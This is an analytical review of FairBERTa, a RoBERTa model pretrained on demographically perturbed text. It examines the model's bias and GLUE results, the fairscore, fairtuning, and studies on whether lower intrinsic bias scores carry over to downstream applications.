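Algorithm 1 doesn't balance the pronouns in this case. Among sentences with "he" or "she", the share of "she" falls from 90% to 10%, an exact reversal of the stereotype. In general, if an axis has k attributes, a group that starts with a share p ends up with

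(1 − p) ÷ (k − 1)

This leaves the groups equal only if they started equal. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of gendered sentences in Wikipedia are about men. The same rule would turn a 70–30 split between men and women into 15% men, 35% women and 50% non-binary or underspecified. Many readers would not read the last group as non-binary, since "they" can also refer to several people or to someone whose gender is unknown.

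Allowing the current attribute as a target would fix the problem, as would keeping the original text and adding every alternative. Meta AI's public announcement, *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022), describes the second approach, with an example that adds "She likes her grandma" and "They like their grandma" to "He likes his grandma". For pretraining, however, Qian and colleagues replaced the original text and kept the size fixed so that they could compare FairBERTa directly with RoBERTa.

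### Why real passages change less

Qian and colleagues divided the corpus into passages of 256 tokens, rather than single sentences about one person, and selected one word in each passage. The perturber is supposed to change only the person that word refers to, and only on one axis. If a passage mentions a nurse, a doctor and a patient, at least two of them normally keep their gender, and all three do if the selected word concerns race or age.

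Let q be the proportion of nurses whose gender changes. A pronoun that starts with a share p then ends up with

(1 − q) × p + q × (1 − p) ÷ 2

| Proportion changed (q) | "she" | "he" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 1/4 | 69% | 19% | 12.5% |
| 1/2 | 47.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| 2/3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 5% | 45% | 50% |

The pronouns balance when two-thirds of the nurses change gender. If fewer change, the stereotype weakens but remains, and if more change, it reverses. A procedure can therefore overcorrect on isolated sentences and still correct too little on real text.

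The chance that a particular person's demographics change also depends on the wording of the passage. Suppose a passage contains "she" and "her" for one person, "he" for another, and "Asian" for a third. If all the axes share one set K, each pronoun adds two entries and "Asian" adds five, making eleven. The woman's gender then has a 4/11 (36%) chance of changing, the man's gender a 2/11 (18%) chance, and the third person's race a 5/11 (45%) chance. Gender is more likely to change for people described with a greater variety of gendered words, so a main character's gender changes more often than that of someone mentioned in passing.

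Qian and colleagues did not report how many of the people in the corpus were changed. The closest figure comes from *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), which used the same perturber on a much smaller corpus. It changed 84.9% of the chunks, 79.0% by gender and 5.9% by race, and left out age because it produced more errors. But the chunks were only 128 tokens long, and if the first word selected had no effect, the researchers tried others until something changed. A changed chunk can also contain people who stay the same. In one example, Catherine becomes Cameron and "she" becomes "he", but Joseph is unchanged.

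FairBERTa trained on sequences of up to 512 tokens, long enough to hold two passages from the same document. Because each passage was rewritten separately, a character could be a woman in the first half of a sequence and a man in the second. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had swapped whole documents to avoid this problem.

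## FairBERTa and its results on bias and GLUE, 2022

Qian and colleagues compared FairBERTa, which they pretrained on text altered by the perturber, with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on the original text. They concluded that FairBERTa was fairer and performed just as well. The evidence for greater fairness is strongest for gender and mixed for race and age. The results rule out a large loss in performance, but not a loss of about one point.

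### Two comparisons of unequal quality

The models in the smaller comparison train for 100,000 steps on 16GB of books and Wikipedia articles. Those in the larger one train for 500,000 steps on RoBERTa's full 160GB, which adds news, web pages and stories. All the models are the base size, with 12 layers. Pretraining FairBERTa on the larger dataset took about three days on 256 GPUs.

The 16GB comparison is the cleaner of the two, because Qian and colleagues trained both models with the same settings. At 160GB they trained only FairBERTa and compared it with the RoBERTa model released in 2019. According to FairBERTa's Hugging Face page, it uses the same parameters as RoBERTa. However, the published settings differ in two constants of Adam, the algorithm that updates a model's weights. β₂ is 0.999 for FairBERTa and 0.98 in *RoBERTa* (2019), and ε is 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁶. This could be a mistake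 in a table, but if it isn't, the two models differ in more than their training text.

The paper and the Hugging Face page also give different passage lengths for the rewriting, 256 and 512 tokens respectively. Longer passages would leave more of the people mentioned in the text unchanged.

Even in the 16GB comparison, the two texts differ in more than demographics. Qian and colleagues noticed that the perturber also corrects typos and capitalization. For example, it turned "i would be eleven years old in march" into "I would be twenty years old in March". FairBERTa therefore learned from slightly tidier text. To separate the effect of tidier text from the effect of demographic changes, they would have needed a third model, trained on text that the perturber had copied out without changing anyone's gender, race or age.

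### Bias before fine-tuning

The table gives the intrinsic test results. Lower is better for HolisticBias (the percentage of descriptor pairs that the model treats differently) and for WEAT and SEAT (the percentage of significant tests). A CrowS-Pairs score of 50 is neutral.

| Measure | RoBERTa, 16GB | FairBERTa, 16GB | RoBERTa, 160GB | FairBERTa, 160GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
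| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| WEAT/SEAT, significant tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

Of the 14 comparisons, FairBERTa did better in ten, worse in three and the same in one. Gender bias fell at both data sizes on the two measures that report it separately. Racial bias fell on HolisticBias, though by less than a point at 160GB, and rose on CrowS-Pairs at 160GB. At each size, age bias fell on one measure and rose on the other, but the measure that improved at one size worsened at the other.

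The largest improvement is on HolisticBias for gender at 16GB, where the score fell by 45%. At 160GB it fell by only 12%, and FairBERTa still treated more than a third of the descriptor pairs differently. The type of text may explain the gap. The perturber was trained partly on books and Wikipedia, which make up the entire 16GB corpus, and it may rewrite web pages less reliably. The gap could also be due to chance, since there is only one FairBERTa of each size.

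WEAT and SEAT show the clearest improvement at 160GB. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 tests, which implies that the number of significant ones fell from 18 to 11. These tests reuse many of the same words, so they are far from 30 independent pieces of evidence. Counting significant tests also exaggerates small changes near the threshold, because a test whose p-value rises from just under 0.05 to just over it is no longer counted. Earlier results from Qian and colleagues break the tests down by group for the 16GB models. The number of significant tests fell from nine to five for race and from six to four for gender, while the two age tests remained significant. The average size of the significant effects fell from 0.73 to 0.62.

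On CrowS-Pairs, FairBERTa's improvement on gender amounted to one sentence pair out of 262 at 16GB and nine at 160GB. But it preferred the stereotype in 19 more pairs out of 516 on race at 160GB, and in 11 more out of 87 on age at 16GB. Qian and colleagues suggested that noise in the CrowS-Pairs data might partly explain why the measures disagree, and other researchers have found many faults in the dataset.

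"Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP" gives a different explanation for the age result. Writers express age in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago" and "I am a child", and some of these require arithmetic. The perturber can rewrite "eleven years old", but it may miss less direct statements. That would explain why FairBERTa didn't improve on RoBERTa, but not why it did worse on HolisticBias at 160GB.

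The two RoBERTa models, neither trained on perturbed text, show how much bias scores can vary without perturbation. Their age scores are 50.6 and 66.7 on CrowS-Pairs, and 42.9 and 36.4 on HolisticBias. The models differ in the amount of text and training, so these gaps don't measure chance alone, but they do show that ordinary pretraining choices can change age scores at least as much as perturbation did. On HolisticBias for gender, the two models differ by 4.5 points, about as much as the improvement from perturbation at 160GB but far less than the 16.2-point improvement at 16GB.

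*The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) describes a method for finding "social bias neurons", the units that contribute most to a model's biased predictions, and applies it to the released FairBERTa. FairBERTa had almost as many of these units as RoBERTa, an average of 10.06 compared with 10.35, but more of them were in the early layers. The first two of the 12 layers held 26.0% of them in FairBERTa and 2.9% in RoBERTa. The researchers think FairBERTa may be less biased because these units are farther from the final layers, which produce the output. If so, perturbed pretraining weakened the influence of biased associations without removing them. But this is again a comparison of two separately trained models, and nobody has checked how much the location of such units varies between ordinary RoBERTas.

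### GLUE scores

To test performance, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned each model on six GLUE tasks for ten epochs. They tried different learning rates and batch sizes for each task and reported the median of five runs on GLUE's labelled validation set.

| Task | RoBERTa, 16GB | FairBERTa, 16GB | Difference | RoBERTa, 160GB | FairBERTa, 160GB | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 59.81 | 62.81 | +3.00 | 61.36 | 61.57 | +0.21 |
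| SST-2 | 93.92 | 92.66 | −1.26 | 93.50 | 94.61 | +1.11 |
| STS-B | 89.87 | 88.37 | −1.50 | 90.90 | 90.40 | −0.50 |
| QQP | 91.17 | 91.22 | +0.05 | 91.77 | 91.42 | −0.35 |
| RTE | 72.92 | 72.75 | −0.17 | 75.50 | 76.90 | +1.40 |
| QNLI | 91.89 | 92.13 | +0.24 | 92.70 | 92.99 | +0.29 |
| Average | 83.26 | 83.32 | +0.06 | 84.29 | 84.65 | +0.36 |

The GLUE averages are almost equal, with FairBERTa's slightly higher at both 16GB and 160GB. At 16GB, however, FairBERTa is half a point behind on average if CoLA, the grammar task, is excluded. Differences on single tasks also change direction, as on SST-2, where FairBERTa scored more than a point lower at 16GB and more than a point higher at 160GB. Its 1.40-point lead on RTE is a difference of about four examples.

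STS-B, which tests how well a model rates the similarity of two sentences, is the task where FairBERTa is most likely to have a real loss. It scored lower there at both sizes, and also when the researchers fine-tuned the models on perturbed data. People rate a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman as less similar than two sentences about a man. A model that has learned to treat men and women alike may miss some of that difference, which is a plausible but untested explanation for the lower scores.

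The earlier set of results includes GLUE scores for the same released RoBERTa. Its average there was 84.60 instead of 84.29, and its RTE score was 77.6 instead of 75.5. Fine-tuning the same model again can therefore shift the average by almost as much as FairBERTa's lead at 160GB.

Those results also include a pair of models trained on only 3GB of text, which the later tables omit. FairBERTa did worse there, averaging 79.1 to RoBERTa's 79.9 and trailing by 2.9 points on RTE. The differences at the three sizes are −0.8, +0.1 and +0.4. Treating them as three repeats of one experiment gives an average difference of −0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to +1.4. This calculation is crude, since the effect may depend on corpus size. Qian and colleagues found no sign of a general loss in performance, and an average loss of three points is unlikely, but their results do not rule out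 a loss of one point.

*RoBERTa* reports 63.6 on CoLA and 94.8 on SST-2, both higher than FairBERTa's scores, while Qian and colleagues got 61.36 and 93.50 from the same released model. The fairest comparison is still between two models that the same team fine-tuned in the same way, and it favours FairBERTa slightly. But the two teams' results for RoBERTa differ by more than most of the gaps between FairBERTa and RoBERTa, so the small gains are no reason to think that perturbation improves performance.

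### The fairscore

Qian and colleagues also wanted to measure bias on the tasks themselves. Existing extrinsic tests such as Winogender need specially written sentences for each task, so they proposed the fairscore, which needs only the task's own test data and the perturber. For a classifier f and a set X of test examples,

fairscore = number of x in X for which f(x) ≠ f(x̃) ÷ size of X

where x̃ is the perturbed version of x. They express it as a percentage and include only examples that mention someone's demographics. When an example has two parts, the perturber rewrites them together, so that a person who becomes Lisa in the first part is also Lisa in the second.

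Suppose a film review contains the phrase "his healthy sense of satire is light and fun", and the perturbed version replaces "his" with "their". If the model calls one version positive and the other negative, the pair counts towards the fairscore, regardless of the direction of the change or whether either answer is correct. A model that gives the same answer to every input would have a perfect fairscore of zero, so the score means little without the model's accuracy.

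The fairscore measures bias only if the correct answer stays the same after the text is perturbed. Qian and colleagues gave an example where it changes, with the premise "John saw his aunt" and the hypothesis "John saw his uncle". The hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. If the perturber changes the aunt to a man, both sentences become "John saw his uncle", and the hypothesis now follows. A good model should change its answer, but the fairscore would count that change as bias.

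One expert relabelled 25 perturbed examples from each of five tasks to check how often the original labels still applied. The expert's labels matched the originals in all 25 cases for RTE, CoLA and SST-2, in 21 for QNLI and in 20 for QQP. Some of the disagreements came from mistakes in the original data. For example, one QNLI question is about when Alexander Dyce left his books to a museum, but the sentence labelled as answering it is about books left by John Forster. The perturber had changed only "John" to "Jay". The five disagreements in QQP involved sexually explicit questions, whose meaning changed more drastically.

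The check makes it likely that most labels remain correct after perturbation, but it is too small to support how Qian and colleagues use the fairscore. Even 25 agreements out of 25 are compatible with a true error rate of about one in ten, and the fairscores range from 0.5% to 7.6%, so some of the changed answers could be correct. Qian and colleagues also do not compare demographic perturbations with harmless edits. A classifier that changes 3% of its answers when someone's name changes may change just as many when a synonym replaces an unrelated word, in which case the fairscore would partly measure general instability.

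### Perturbed pretraining, fairtuning or both

Developers who can't afford new pretraining can perturb the fine-tuning data instead, which Qian and colleagues call fairtuning. They ran the perturber over each task's training examples, kept the labels and the number of examples, and adjusted the sampling so that changes of race were not too rare. The perturber changed between 20.5% (QQP) and 47% (RTE) of the examples. They could then separate the effects of perturbing the pretraining data from those of perturbing the fine-tuning data. These are the fairscores for the 160GB models, where lower is better. The example counts are estimates based on each development set's size and the reported percentages.

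| Task | Examples scored | Neither | Perturbed pretraining only | Fairtuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | about 476 | 6.93 | 5.88 | 3.78 | 4.41 |
| SST-2 | about 196 | 2.55 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| QQP | about 8,300 | 7.60 | 5.56 | 3.22 | 2.86 |
| RTE | about 124 | 4.03 | 3.23 | 6.45 | 6.45 |
| QNLI | about 1,700 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Average | | 4.66 | 3.57 | 3.23 | 3.19 |

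In the 160GB models, perturbed pretraining alone lowered the average by 1.09 points and fairtuning alone lowered it by 1.43. Together they lowered it by 1.47, so adding perturbed pretraining to fairtuning gained only 0.04 points. Qian and colleagues describe the two treatments as additive. That fits the 16GB models, whose averages were 4.75 with neither treatment, 4.25 with perturbed pretraining, 4.08 with fairtuning and 3.39 with both. At 160GB, additive effects would have given an average of about 2.1 with both treatments, but the actual average was 3.19.

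The average gives each task equal weight, although QQP has more than 40 times as many scored examples as SST-2. On SST-2, each changed prediction adds 0.51 points to the score, so the best score in the table means that only one prediction changed. Perturbed pretraining reduced the number of changed predictions from five to two on SST-2 and from five to four on RTE. This reduction of four predictions accounts for over two-fifths of the fall in the average from 4.66 to 3.57.

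Only QQP has enough examples for a firm conclusion about these particular models. Perturbed pretraining reduced the number of changed answers from about 630 to 460, and fairtuning reduced it to about 270. Using both reduced it to about 240, but the difference between 270 and 240 could be due to chance. The 16GB models show the same pattern, with 6.89% of answers changed with neither treatment, 5.61% with perturbed pretraining, 3.43% with fairtuning and 3.34% with both. On this task, then, perturbed pretraining makes a model more consistent after ordinary fine-tuning but adds little or nothing when the fine-tuning data are perturbed too. QQP is also the task where the expert disagreed with the most labels.

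Fairtuning did not help on RTE. In the 160GB models, the number of changed answers rose from five to eight for RoBERTa and from four to eight for FairBERTa. These numbers are too small to show that fairtuning does harm.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether fairtuning lowers accuracy on the original, unperturbed development sets:

| Average GLUE score | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fairtuning |
|---|---|---|
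| RoBERTa, 16GB | 83.26 | 82.37 |
| FairBERTa, 16GB | 83.32 | 82.38 |
| RoBERTa, 160GB | 84.29 | 83.91 |
| FairBERTa, 160GB | 84.65 | 84.09 |

Qian and colleagues concluded that fairtuned models match ordinary ones. The average score fell slightly for all four models, by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and these losses are more consistent than the differences between FairBERTa and RoBERTa. Of the 24 scores on individual tasks, 18 fell, three rose and three stayed the same. CoLA fell by 1.0 to 1.7 points in every model and STS-B by 0.7 to 1.2. The largest drop was 2.72 points on RTE, for the smaller FairBERTa, which they attributed to the task's small size.

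Fairtuning therefore probably reduces task performance slightly. On CoLA, one possible cause is that the perturber corrects grammar as it rewrites, which makes the label wrong when it repairs a sentence marked "unacceptable". The expert found no such case among 25 examples, but even a few per cent of wrong labels could affect the score.

### One pretraining run of each kind

Each GLUE score is based on five fine-tuning runs that all start from the same pretrained model. Qian and colleagues report no second FairBERTa pretrained with a different random seed. This is understandable, since a second run at the larger size would have taken about 18,000 more GPU hours, but without one it's unclear how much of the difference between the models comes from the training text rather than the random seed.

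Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT with 25 random seeds and showed that chance in pretraining greatly affects its gender bias. For comparing a new method with a single existing model, they recommend training several models with the new method and reporting where the existing model falls within their range. They advise interpreting even that result conservatively, because nobody knows how much the existing model would vary. Qian and colleagues compared one FairBERTa with one existing RoBERTa at 160GB, so their results give no range for either model.

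Having few test items also adds uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues found no clear difference in Winogender bias between full and continued pretraining on swapped text. The same difference looked convincing (p = 0.005) when they accounted for the random seeds but not for the small number of occupations in the test. FairBERTa's bias scores have no estimate of either kind of uncertainty.

RoBERTa's bias also depends on when training stops. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, used sentences such as "[blank] is a nurse" for 923 professions and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". They followed one RoBERTa training run over its second half, long after its performance at predicting words had levelled off. For every profession, the ratio's standard deviation over time was at least 21% of its average, and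 for one it was 95%. They also compared five BERT models with different seeds, whose scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60.

Tang and Jiang concluded that a single pretraining run doesn't give a reliable estimate of gender bias. Their results don't transfer directly to FairBERTa, because they looked at each profession separately, and a score that combines hundreds of sentences should fluctuate less. The 16-point fall on HolisticBias for gender is probably too large to come from chance differences between pretraining runs, although this is a judgement, not a calculation. Changes of one to five points elsewhere in the bias table could easily be due to chance. Trhlik and colleagues found similar trends in a much smaller experiment in 2026, which provides some support.

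### The perturber as both treatment and test

The same perturber produced FairBERTa's pretraining text, the fairtuning data and the altered test examples for the fairscore. Any quirk in its output, such as favouring certain replacement names or tidying capital letters, appears in all three. For example, it changed "A black Austin Powers" to "A Asian Austin Powers" without correcting the article. A model trained on millions of such sentences may handle them more reliably than RoBERTa does and so change its answers less often, for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

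The same problem affected the early experiments of Lu and colleagues, who measured bias with the swap they had trained on. Here it probably inflates the benefit of both treatments, especially fairtuning, which uses rewritten examples from the same task. It also hides what the perturber misses. If the perturber regularly misses indirect references to age, for example, FairBERTa won't learn to ignore them and the fairscore won't detect the failure.

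Human rewrites of the test examples would have been a more independent measure, and Qian and colleagues already had workers who could write them. The intrinsic tests avoid this problem because their sentences do not come from the perturber. The HolisticBias and WEAT/SEAT results are therefore the better evidence that perturbed pretraining reduced bias, although they do not measure how a fine-tuned model behaves.

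The choice of performance tests has a similar effect on the second claim. Qian and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size on the same development sets they used for the final scores, which slightly inflates every model's scores and adds noise to the comparison. They left out the GLUE tasks that rarely mention people, which was sensible for the fairscore and also makes the remaining tasks more likely to reveal worse performance on text about people. But all six remaining tasks use short texts and require only a rating or a choice between a few answers. None tests whether the model can recall facts about a person, where one would first expect a problem because the training text may change Queen Victoria to King Victor.

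### What Qian and colleagues warned against

Qian and colleagues worried that names like FairBERTa and fairscore might encourage "fairwashing", in which a developer uses a good score to declare a model safe. They wrote that a model that does well on their measures is not necessarily fair. They called the work "something of an existence proof" for neural perturbation and did not recommend it for every task.

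Qian et al. advised against using the perturber on data for detecting misinformation, because it changes facts about real people. They acknowledged that it weakens harmless associations along with harmful ones, a point that was later debated. They also discussed the limits of their racial categories, which come from the US census.

They were most specific about hate speech. Some definitions count a remark as hateful only if it targets a marginalised group. Under these definitions, changing an insult against women into one against men can change the correct label, and the fairscore would penalise a classifier for correctly changing its prediction. The fairscore also treats a change that harms a minority the same as one that harms a majority. They also cited experiments in which BERT models trained on counterfactual examples of hate speech performed better on unfamiliar data but more often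 flagged harmless mentions of a group as hateful.

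## Whether lower bias scores carry over to applications, since 2021

The best evidence that perturbed pretraining reduced FairBERTa's bias comes from intrinsic tests, which are run on the pretrained model before fine-tuning. Users usually deal with a model that developers have since fine-tuned for a task or, in a chatbot, trained to follow instructions. This later training may bring the bias back. Even if the intrinsic score stays low, it may be a poor guide to how the model treats people.

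If fine-tuning undoes the effect of perturbed pretraining, the method fails, at least for fine-tuned models. The method may still work if bias scores do not predict how a model behaves in applications, but the usual evidence for it is then weak.

### Reducing bias in one task and testing it in another

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested survival in three steps:

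1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a first task while applying a method that reduces bias.
2. They discarded the final layer, which produces the answers, and kept the rest of the model.
3. They fine-tuned the model on a second task without reducing bias.

One of their methods penalises the model for relying on particular words, such as "Muslim". The other trains the model so that a second classifier cannot recover gender or dialect from its vectors. The experiments used six datasets and covered three problems: hate speech classifiers that flag harmless mentions of a group, toxicity classifiers that flag harmless African American English, and gender stereotypes about occupations.

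The table shows the results when the two tasks used different datasets. The hate speech rows give the sum, across groups, of the gap between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate. Lower is better except in the toxicity row. The ± figures show the spread between runs.

| Second task and bias measure | Second task only | First task, no bias reduction | First task, with bias reduction | Bias reduction in the second task |
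|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab, false alarm gaps | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 12.2 ± 3.3 | 4.2 ± 1.6 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront, false alarm gaps | 11.5 ± 5.1 | 8.3 ± 2.5 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 3.8 ± 0.4 |
| Toxicity, accuracy on African American English | 78.8 ± 0.3 | 79.0 ± 1.1 | 81.2 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 0.9 |
| Coreference, WinoBias gap | 8.0 ± 0.5 | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 9.3 ± 1.4 | n/a |

Jin and colleagues concluded that the benefit transfers, and performance on the second task hardly changed. But their results show that much of the improvement came from the additional training. On Gab, training on another hate speech dataset without any bias reduction lowered the bias score by six points. Adding bias reduction lowered it by only another 1.8 points, less than the spread between runs. In the coreference experiment, the only one about gender, the debiased model ended up more biased than one that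 had skipped the first task.

The effect was larger when both tasks used the same kind of data. With one half of the Gab dataset as the first task and the other half as the second, the score was 21.5 without a first task, 17.7 after an ordinary first task and 10.0 after a first task with bias reduction. Pretraining text usually resembles the task data much less than these halves resemble each other, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect from pretraining.

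### Changing the pretrained model directly

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They also used RoBERTa, and tested it on two tasks. In the first, Bias-in-Bios, the model predicts which of 28 occupations a person has from a biography with the pronouns removed. The dataset has about 400,000 biographies. For each occupation, they measured bias as the ratio between the share of women and the share of men the model classifies correctly, inferring gender from the original pronouns. In the second task, the model decides whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages are toxic. Here they measured bias by how often it wrongly flags comments that mention a demographic group.

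Before fine-tuning the model, researchers added random noise to its word vectors, subtracted a gender direction with SentenceDebias, or replaced all its weights with random ones, which amounts to skipping pretraining.

These changes made little difference to bias on the biographies. With SentenceDebias at any strength, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons when they were male as when they were female. A model without pretraining was less accurate (80.4%, down from 86.3%), but its biases across occupations closely matched those of the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.93. On toxicity, the correlation was 0.64, and the typical bias fell somewhat, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not.

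Steed and colleagues then used regression to compare two possible sources of the final bias:

| Change | Associated change in the final bias measure |
|---|---|
| Biographies: intrinsic gender gap falls by 0.3 on a log scale | Ratio of women to men recognised rises by 0.5% |
| Biographies: share of women in an occupation's training data rises by 10% | The same ratio rises by 6.5% |
| Toxicity: intrinsic negative sentiment towards a group rises by 0.1 | False alarms rise by 3.7% |
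| Toxicity: share of toxic comments among those mentioning a group rises by 10% | False alarms rise by 6.3% |

The 0.3 in the first row is about what SentenceDebias achieved for nurses, and the 0.1 in the third row is one standard deviation. In both tasks, the fine-tuning data explained more of the final bias than the pretrained model did. These findings are associations, though, and when Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men and women within each occupation, the biases barely changed. The bias evidently comes from how people write about women and men in each occupation as well as from how many of each there are.

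### Why the two studies differ

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues reduced bias while the model was learning to classify labelled examples, so it could learn not to rely on group words. Steed and colleagues changed the model before it had learned any task. They considered their results broadly consistent with those of Jin and colleagues, since both indicate that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

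Jin and colleagues asked whether any of the benefit remains after more training, while Steed and colleagues asked how much of the final bias comes from the pretrained model. A small benefit can remain even if most of the final bias comes from another source.

Neither study rewrote pretraining text, but the result for the model without pretraining is relevant to perturbation. That model started with no stereotypes and still learned almost the same biases from the biographies. Removing stereotypes from pretraining therefore can't be enough to prevent bias on such a task, which counts against perturbed pretraining itself as well as the evidence for it. However, a model pretrained on swapped text might avoid these biases if it learned to ignore gender, which a model with random weights has not learned to do.

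Another experiment by Steed and colleagues suggests where perturbed pretraining could help. They removed every comment that mentioned certain groups from the toxicity training data. The pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias as before (a correlation of 0.93), while the model without pretraining lost it (0.09). An ordinary RoBERTa classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Pretraining can therefore supply a bias when the task data don't mention a group, and better pretraining text might prevent that. But this would help only in limited cases, because a few mentions in the task data were enough for the model without pretraining to learn the bias.

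### Fine-tuning models that trained on swapped text

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this directly in *How Far Can It Go?*. They took the BERT and ALBERT models that Webster and colleagues had pretrained on gender-swapped Wikipedia, along with models debiased by two other methods, and fine-tuned them to classify biographies and toxic comments. None of the methods consistently reduced bias on these tasks when used alone. The researchers recommended combining them with measures applied to the task itself.

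They also checked whether the treatments had removed gender information or only hidden it from the usual tests. They trained a classifier to distinguish the vectors of words like "she" and "woman" from those of "he" and "man", then applied it to words that are only stereotypically gendered, such as "nurse" and "engineer". If the classifier predicts the stereotypical gender, the association is still there. They concluded that the treated models kept significant gender information, and that each treatment could hide bias from some intrinsic measures but not all.

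Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested continued training on swapped text. They started with seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT and made three treated copies of each, one with CDA on news commentary, one with more dropout and one with a method that removes gender from the model's vectors. In general, the treatments lowered bias on three intrinsic measures. After fine-tuning, bias was lower on Webster and colleagues' sentence-similarity test, but higher on occupation prediction and on an inference test. (The inference test checks whether the model treats "The accountant ate a bagel" as evidence that a man, or a woman, ate one.)

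Kaneko and colleagues attributed the difference to the amount of fine-tuning. The similarity task has 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for occupations and 393,000 for inference, so the model has less opportunity to relearn stereotypes. They measured two of the models every 500 steps and found that bias rose during fine-tuning on all three tasks, in both the treated and untreated versions. They said this contradicted Jin and colleagues, who had tested only one model but used six datasets covering three kinds of bias, an evaluation Kaneko and colleagues wrongly described as limited to two gender datasets.

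The explanation fits the results of Webster and colleagues, whose swapped models improved greatly on sentence similarity but not on biographies. It does not fit the results for FairBERTa, which had a better fairscore than RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning on QQP, even though this question-matching task has more training examples than occupation prediction.

The type of task may matter more than its size. Words associated with women help predict that the subject of a biography is a nurse, so fine-tuning on biographies rewards the model for relearning that link. Whether two questions mean the same thing seldom depends on anyone's gender, so there is less to relearn. None of these studies tested this explanation, and the fairscore may understate FairBERTa's bias because the perturber used to compute the score also produced the model's training text. If the explanation is right, perturbed pretraining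 is least useful for tasks like screening job applicants, where people worry most about stereotypes.

### Do intrinsic scores predict behaviour?

The second condition is that intrinsic scores correlate with a model's behavior in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with hundreds of models based on the older kind of word vector, which stays the same in every context. They made the vectors more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text or by adjusting the trained vectors. They then compared WEAT scores with bias in coreference and hate speech detection, in English and Spanish.

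The two measures were positively correlated in only a few cases, most clearly in English coreference with word2vec vectors. With fastText, the other method for making vectors, that task showed no significant correlation. For recall in English hate speech detection (the share of hateful posts the system catches), the correlation was moderately positive when the researchers moved the vectors and moderately negative when they changed the training text, which is the procedure closer to perturbation.

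Some of the mismatch arose because the bias metrics and the tasks tested different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using WEAT word lists taken from the task's own test data. Correlations with WinoBias were then moderate to high, but those with hate speech remained close to zero. Even when vectors had a WEAT score of zero, the F1 gap on WinoBias was about 0.1.

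*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a similar dependence on the data. An intrinsic measure correlated strongly with behaviour on a task when both used the same dataset. When the researchers calculated the measure on WinoBias instead, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in bias on the task.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 public models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each measure, the researchers calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups, then correlated these figures across models. Correlations between the intrinsic measures and bias in toxicity or sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73. Between StereoSet and stereotypes in generated text, the correlations were −0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion, none significant.

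Matching the measures more closely again raised the correlation between them. When Cao and colleagues replaced an intrinsic test's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Other correlations improved much less. For race, using only the groups that StereoSet and the generation test shared raised the correlation from −0.18 to 0.08.

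Kaneko and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ across their 28 models, including the treated ones. It is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order, about 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Each cell gives the correlation with the intrinsic score before and after fine-tuning. AULA is a variant of the CrowS-Pairs score that shows the model the whole sentence unmasked.

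| Bias on the task | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation prediction | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.20 / 0.11 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53 / 0.38 | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.17 |

Only three of the 18 figures were significant. These were both figures for StereoSet with sentence similarity and the 0.30 for AULA with inference. CrowS-Pairs, which provides much of the evidence for and against swapped text, predicted none of the three behaviours.

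Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, fine-tuned five models on biographies and got more mixed results. Bias on the task correlated strongly with some intrinsic measures, including a version of SEAT that uses the tested word's vector instead of the whole sentence's, and less strongly with CrowS-Pairs. The researchers recommended testing fairness on the task itself.

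### What a low correlation can and cannot show

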